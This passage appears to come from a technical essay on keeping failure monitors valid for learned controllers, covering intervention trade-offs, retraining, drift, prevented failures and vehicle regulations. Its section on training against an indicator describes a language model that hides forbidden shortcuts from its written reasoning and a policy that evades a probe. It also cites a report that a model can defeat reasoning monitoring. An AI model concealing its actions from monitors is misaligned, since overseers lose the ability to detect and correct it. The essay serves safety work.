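An intervention raises the success rate only if the failure rate p is greater than d/(r + d), where r is the share of failures it rescues and d is the share of successes it disrupts. In a pilot with 50 household tasks, Qwen failed 89.3% of the time, and the intervention rescued about 12% of the failures and disrupted about 56% of the successes. The success rate therefore rose by about 4.7 percentage points (0.893 × 0.12 − 0.107 × 0.56), because few runs would have succeeded without the intervention.

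The AUROC of 0.94 may overstate how well the critic recognized failing runs, because its test data came from only 21 tasks and, according to Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues, the study pooled runs from different tasks. But Vasudev and colleagues' estimate suggests that a better critic would not have helped much. They estimated that intervening only on runs that would have failed would add 4.0 to 7.7 points on the question-answering tasks, because the agents often failed even after an intervention.

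Most of the harm came from the interruption itself. Qwen succeeded 57% of the time with no interruptions, 51% when the critic interrupted it at its usual threshold, and 49% when it was interrupted at random just as often. Nearly all the disrupted runs were interrupted in their first two steps, when the agent was about to succeed. Vasudev and colleagues therefore recommend banning very early interventions. That is reasonable for answering questions, but a vehicle may need a warning in the first second.

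The same calculation applies to collisions. In the earlier example of 10,000 missions, ten would end in a collision, and the alarm caught nine of them but also stopped about 500 safe missions. Suppose that stopping prevents eight of the nine collisions, and that one unnecessary stop in 100 causes a new collision because a truck is following too closely. The alarm then prevents eight collisions and causes about five. If one unnecessary stop in 50 causes a collision, the alarm causes about ten, more than it prevents.

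A controller fit for release has a very low failure rate p, so even a small disruption rate can outweigh the benefit of intervening. Vasudev and colleagues recommend measuring p, r and d before release by running 50 to 100 tasks with and without the intervention. A pilot of that size would show almost nothing about collisions this rare, so the comparison has to use simulated missions that start close to danger.

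### After the policy is retrained

Even if responding to an alarm does more good than harm at release, the alarm can become less accurate later. Retraining is the easiest cause to foresee, since engineers know when it happens. Jadhav and colleagues measured something close to its effect on 434 recorded runs of real robot arms, controlled by vision-language-action policies that had learned from human demonstrations. When they fitted a monitor to one task and then used it unadjusted on another task or another version of the policy, its average AUROC within a task fell from 0.62 to 0.54.

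Most of these switches changed both the task and the policy's weights, so the drop can't be attributed to retraining alone. One of the four kinds of policy showed no drop, although the monitor had been weak on it from the start.

When an indicator stops being valid, failing runs no longer score higher than safe ones. Operators can easily overlook this because the number of alarms may stay the same. Recalibrating the threshold can hide the problem, because it returns the false-alarm rate to its target without changing the order of the scores, so the alarm may go off on the wrong runs.

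Engineers can keep an alarm valid by releasing it together with the policy it monitors. Before each release, they can run the old and new policies from the same fixed set of difficult starting positions. If the alarm separates failing runs from safe ones less well under the new policy, they refit it before release. In the meantime, they can use an alarm based on braking distance, whose meaning doesn't depend on the policy's weights.

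### When the surroundings drift

Drift is harder to notice because nobody plans it. Lamps dim, someone bumps a camera, or a gripper wears down. One symptom is a change in the share of safe runs that set off the alarm. A drop in that share is more dangerous than a rise because it looks like good news.

Jadhav and colleagues developed Streaming Failure Forecasting to deal with drift. Their monitor reads a robot policy's activations through a small network that stays fixed after release. Only the final layer, a weighted sum of 130 numbers, keeps learning. After each run, the monitor refits those weights to the outcomes so far, while a penalty keeps them close to their original values. It receives no information about what has changed.

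The alarm threshold also moves, but only after safe runs, because a false alarm can happen only on a safe run. Scores lie between 0 and 1, and the target false-alarm rate is 10%. The threshold rises by 0.045 after a safe run that set off the alarm and falls by 0.005 after one that didn't. These changes cancel out when one safe run in ten sets off the alarm.

After 1,000 safe runs, this rule guarantees an average false-alarm rate within about 2 percentage points of the target, whatever the scores are. The guarantee applies to the period as a whole, not to each set of conditions within it, and it does not limit missed failures.

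In simulations with dimmer light, recoloured objects, a moved camera or worn parts, the overall false-alarm rate was 8.2% to 8.9%. It rose to between 19% and 37% when the light and the objects changed together. Between 45% and 78% of runs failed under these conditions, which left few safe runs for setting the threshold. At 78%, a block of 60 runs contains only about 13 safe ones. A monitor with the same threshold rule but fixed weights had somewhat lower false-alarm rates under these conditions, at 14% to 28%.

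Operators who use such a monitor therefore need a separate limit on the failure rate. If half of all runs are failing, they should stop work and find out why rather than wait for the alarm to adapt.

### When prevented failures look like false alarms

When people act on an alarm and prevent the accidents it predicts, they can also remove the evidence that it works. Suppose 100 out of every 10,000 missions would end in a collision if nobody intervened. The alarm goes off in 80 of them, and in 198 of the 9,900 safe missions. For the first 10,000 missions, the team records the alarms but doesn't act on them. For the next 10,000, each alarm stops the vehicle, which always prevents the collision.

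| What the log shows | Alarms only recorded | Alarms stop the vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms | 278 | 278 |
| Alarms followed by a collision | 80 | 0 |
| Collisions without an alarm | 20 | 20 |
| Apparent share of alarms that are real | 29% | 0% |
| Apparent miss rate | 20% | 100% |
| Apparent false-alarm rate | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The alarm is equally accurate in both periods, and in the second it prevents four-fifths of all collisions. But someone who read only the second column would conclude that every alarm was false and every collision was missed. This problem shows up as a sudden fall in the share of confirmed alarms just after the response is introduced, together with a fall in collisions.

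A self-adjusting threshold can repeat the same mistake automatically. Under Jadhav and colleagues' rule, each prevented collision would count as a safe run with an alarm and raise the threshold. In a simulation, they let the threshold respond to failing runs as well as safe ones, so correct alarms also counted as errors. The false-alarm rate fell to 0.5%, but the monitor flagged only 29% of failing runs instead of 94%.

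In the main tests, alarms never stopped a run, so the monitor always learned the true outcome. In another test, the robot stopped at about half of the first alarms, and those outcomes were withheld from the part of the monitor that ranks runs. The monitor ranked runs almost as well as before. The threshold still received those outcomes, so its behaviour without them remains untested.

The best remedy is to find out what would have happened without the response. If a simulator can restore the situation at the moment of the alarm, engineers can let the run continue from there. If doing this for every alarm is too slow, they can choose a random tenth of the alarms and count each result ten times. In the example, they would continue about 28 runs and see about eight collisions, which gives an estimate of 80. Doing this with a real vehicle and a real pillar would be too dangerous, though a foam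 pillar might be acceptable.

Engineers can also use evidence that remains after the response, such as the vehicle's speed and distance at the moment of the alarm. These show whether the vehicle could still have stopped if it had started braking half a second later. A vehicle that couldn't have stopped wouldn't necessarily have crashed, because the policy might have braked by itself, but the check separates close calls from alarms in open space.

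### When training works against the indicator

In the last form of decay, the system learns during training to produce good readings without becoming safer. Suppose a language model takes a forbidden shortcut in 40 out of 100 tasks and mentions it in its written reasoning in 30 of them. If the developers then penalize every mention, the model might still take 40 shortcuts after more training but mention only 10.

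Counting only the mentions would show a fall of two-thirds, even though the model was no safer. The count would also be a worse indicator, because it would miss 30 of the 40 shortcuts instead of 10.

Most RL controllers don't write out any reasoning, but they can go wrong in the same way. Suppose developers subtract a point from the delivery vehicle's reward for every alarm from a probe. The policy can then gain the same reward by keeping away from obstacles or by approaching them with activations that the probe doesn't recognize.

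A sign that an indicator is no longer valid is that it improves while a measure kept out of training, such as collisions in simulation, does not. Developers can also plant known failures, for instance by making the brakes unresponsive in simulation, and check that the alarm still detects them. Someone also has to check which signals enter the reward, because a mistake in the training code could let an indicator affect it despite a rule against training on that indicator.

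Choosing between versions by their alarm counts puts a weaker form of the same pressure on the indicator. Suppose 20 versions of a policy are equally safe and each averages ten alarms per 1,000 missions. If alarms are independent and the team tests each version on 1,000 missions, there is a 75% chance that at least one version will have five alarms or fewer and so look at least twice as safe as it is. The team can correct for this by testing the chosen version again on new missions.

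Some signals are harder for a system to manipulate because it needs them to do its work. *Gemini 4 Argon*, thezvi's commentary on Google's safety report for that language model, reports that the model can often defeat monitoring of its written reasoning when it has a motive to, but that this hurts its performance on hard tasks. Written reasoning may therefore be a better indicator for hard tasks than for easy ones. A vehicle's distance from a pillar is a more robust indicator than a probe because the policy can change that distance only by driving differently.

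### Should the monitor change with the system?

Bragg and Habli ask whether monitoring and the safety argument should evolve alongside a learning system, instead of relying on indicators chosen in advance. Streaming Failure Forecasting gives some evidence on the monitoring half of the question. The table shows the average AUROC within a task for the recorded robot arms:

| Period | Fixed monitor | Learning monitor |
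|---|---|---|
| Before any switch | 0.62 | 0.56 |
| Runs 1–10 after a switch | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Runs 21–30 after a switch | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| All runs after a switch | 0.54 | 0.66 |

Learning made the monitor worse while nothing had changed and did not help in the first ten runs after a switch, but it helped considerably after that. The learning monitor also did better than one refitted from scratch at the exact moment of the switch, which averaged 0.61. Operators would still need to take extra care just after a change, for example by running the vehicle slowly, until the monitor has learned from enough outcomes.

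These results come from recordings, and Jadhav and colleagues had not yet run the monitor live. The monitor also depends on someone recording each outcome correctly. When a fifth of the outcomes were recorded incorrectly, its AUROC fell by up to 0.04. On the real arms, losing half of the records lowered it by 0.06.

The main objection to an indicator that changes itself is that it is harder to audit. The monitor in use is no longer the one the safety team approved, and it may have adapted to a problem it should have revealed. If a delivery vehicle gradually starts to pass closer to obstacles, its safe missions will get higher risk scores and set off more alarms. A threshold that aims for a fixed false-alarm rate will then rise, just as the staff at Bhopal raised theirs by hand.

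A fixed monitor can become almost useless, so it seems better to limit how far the monitor can change than to keep it fixed. Streaming Failure Forecasting partly does this, because only 130 weights and one threshold can change, and they change by a known formula. With a log of every run, an auditor could recalculate the monitor as it stood on any given day, but the operator would have to keep that log because the method doesn't store past runs.

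A log records what changed but not whether the change was safe. Three further limits on the method seem sensible.

The safety team can set a maximum for the threshold. It can also run a fixed copy of the approved monitor alongside the learning one and hold a review whenever their outputs often differ. Finally, it can let the threshold fall automatically but require a person's consent for any rise above the approved level. This last limit will cause extra false alarms while people decide, which is reasonable where a missed failure could injure someone.

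Safety cases raise the same issue on a larger scale. In 2015, Denney, Pai and Habli proposed "dynamic safety cases", which continually recalculate confidence in a system's safety while it operates. According to Bragg and Habli's summary, the proposal also calls for more formal methods and a mixture of automated and human work. In the proposal's most ambitious form, an RL system would produce its own safety argument and evidence, an idea Bragg and Habli call "highly contentious".

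That caution seems right, but a safety case can be partly automatic. Software can update the figures, such as override encounters per 1,000 kilometres on each type of road. People should still decide what the claims are, which thresholds support them and what counts as a failure. Otherwise a system could meet its safety case because the case had changed to fit it.

### What the rules for automated vehicles require

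Regulators already require some monitoring after release, although they focus more on events than on early warnings. The European Union's Regulation 2022/1426 on fully automated vehicles, as adopted, requires manufacturers to report safety-critical occurrences to the authorities and to report every year on whether performance on the road is consistent with the pre-release assessment. Some reportable occurrences may harm nobody, such as driving outside the approved conditions or failing to reach a safe stop when one is needed.

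A standing order from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, issued in 2021 and amended in 2025, requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving systems. Crashes are lagging indicators, so the reports can reveal a dangerous fleet only after some harm has occurred. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to monitor the general performance of authorized vehicles.

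None of these rules specifies which internal signals a manufacturer should monitor or where to set an alarm. If retraining breaks an alarm, an annual report may not reveal it for months, so manufacturers need their own checks at each release.

Reported incidents are still useful for testing the indicators. When a serious incident comes without warning, Leveson recommends finding out whether an indicator existed but nobody checked it, or nobody had thought of one. If nobody had thought of one, the team should add it and find out why they left it out, since they may have overlooked other assumptions for the same reason.
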